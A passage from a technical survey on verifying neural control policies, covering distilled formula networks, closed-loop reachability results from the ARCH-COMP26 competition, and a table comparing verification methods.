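| Formula network trained to copy the teacher's action | 82% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Formula network trained to copy the teacher's scores | 57% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

The figures for formula networks cover networks whose inputs are conditions taken from the planning problem itself, such as "*x* is at most 5". When the networks had one input for every possible value of every variable, the average formula was about eight times as long and far more verifications timed out.

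Verification became much faster. In one case it took 22,528 seconds for the teacher and 43 seconds for a formula network, which was proved safe. But most of the additional answers were "unsafe", and ordinary testing could often have found those, since random runs showed that 18 of the 21 teachers that had timed out were unsafe. The networks that copied scores were also much worse at reaching the goal, which a safety proof does not check, so a policy that drives in circles forever counts as safe.

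A proof about a student policy (a formula network or a set of trees) does not apply to its teacher, so the guarantee holds only if the student is used. On one transport problem, Putrich and colleagues proved the student safe although its teacher was unsafe.

### Reachability for continuous control

Many neural controllers set a continuous quantity, such as a motor's torque, rather than choosing from a list of actions, and differential equations describe how the system responds. *Closed-loop reachability analysis* starts with a box of possible start states and computes a set that contains every output the network could give for them. It then computes a set that contains every state the system could reach by the next decision, and repeats. If none of the sets of states touches an unsafe region, the controller is safe for the period covered. If the last one lies inside the goal region, the controller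 reaches its goal from every start state in the box.

The computed sets are always a little too large, and each step carries the extra states into the next, so the error tends to grow. Splitting the box into smaller ones limits the error but multiplies the computation.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly friendly competition in which four tools attempted 12 problems, some in several versions. In one problem, a car ahead brakes suddenly and the controller has to keep a safe distance for five seconds. All four tools proved this in under four seconds. The table gives results for the three tools that kept the original rule that the network decides at fixed intervals.

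| Tool | Versions attempted | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously, and it reported on six versions.

Two problems were especially hard. Balancing a pole on a cart requires a decision every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in the ten seconds covered. Only CORA solved this problem, after shrinking each range of start values to 40% of its width. No tool solved the other, a spacecraft docking problem whose speed limit depends nonlinearly on distance, although simulated runs looked fine. On a third problem, CORA proved in 33 seconds that a quadrotor reaches its target height from anywhere in the full start ranges, while JuliaReach could prove this only for ranges a hundredth as wide.

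Training also greatly affected verification time. CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify a navigation controller trained to withstand small disturbances, but 412 seconds for one trained in the ordinary way. All the controllers had at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. The tools settled almost exactly the same versions as in 2025.

One problem close to the policies discussed so far is an aircraft system that gives the pilot one of nine instructions each second, such as "do not climb". At every step, CROWN-Reach applies the test for a sufficient explanation to a box of possible states by proving that every state in it gets the same instruction.

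### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it assumes | What it proves | Where it scales badly | What a failed attempt leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the policy from every start | A finite set of states small enough to visit | Any property, exactly | Number of states reached | Results for the starts already run |
| Sufficient explanations of runs | In the basic form, actions with fixed effects and a policy that picks only applicable ones | Reaching the goal, length and safety, for whole runs from one family of starts | Runs that depend on many facts, or many different action sequences | Every family proved so far |
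| Policy predicate abstraction | Conditions and effects that are linear in the variables, and a solver for the policy | Safety in all reachable states, for runs of any length | Number of conditions, and network size | The conditions found, and an interval in the probabilistic version, but often no proof for any start |
| Bounded model checking | A system and policy written as constraints | Safety up to a fixed number of steps | Length of the run | A proof for the lengths already checked |
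| Closed-loop reachability | Known equations of motion and a small box of starts | Safety or reaching a goal within a fixed time | Long periods, frequent decisions and wide boxes | A safety proof up to the time when the sets became too large, or a proof for a smaller box |

Random runs should come first in any case, because they take little time and expose many unsafe policies. If they find nothing, bounded model checking is a good way to look for short unsafe runs that random testing missed.

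After that, the choice depends mostly on the property. I would try predicate abstraction before explanations for proving safety in a discrete world, especially if runs differ in their actions but are safe for a common reason. It also handles actions with several possible outcomes without following every branch separately. Explanations are better for proving that the policy reaches the goal, for guarantees about its exact actions, or when a partial result would be useful.

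The two methods can also work together. If a completed grouping shows that only some groups of start states have a path to an unsafe group, the rest are already proved safe, and the covering loop can begin with a much smaller set of start states.
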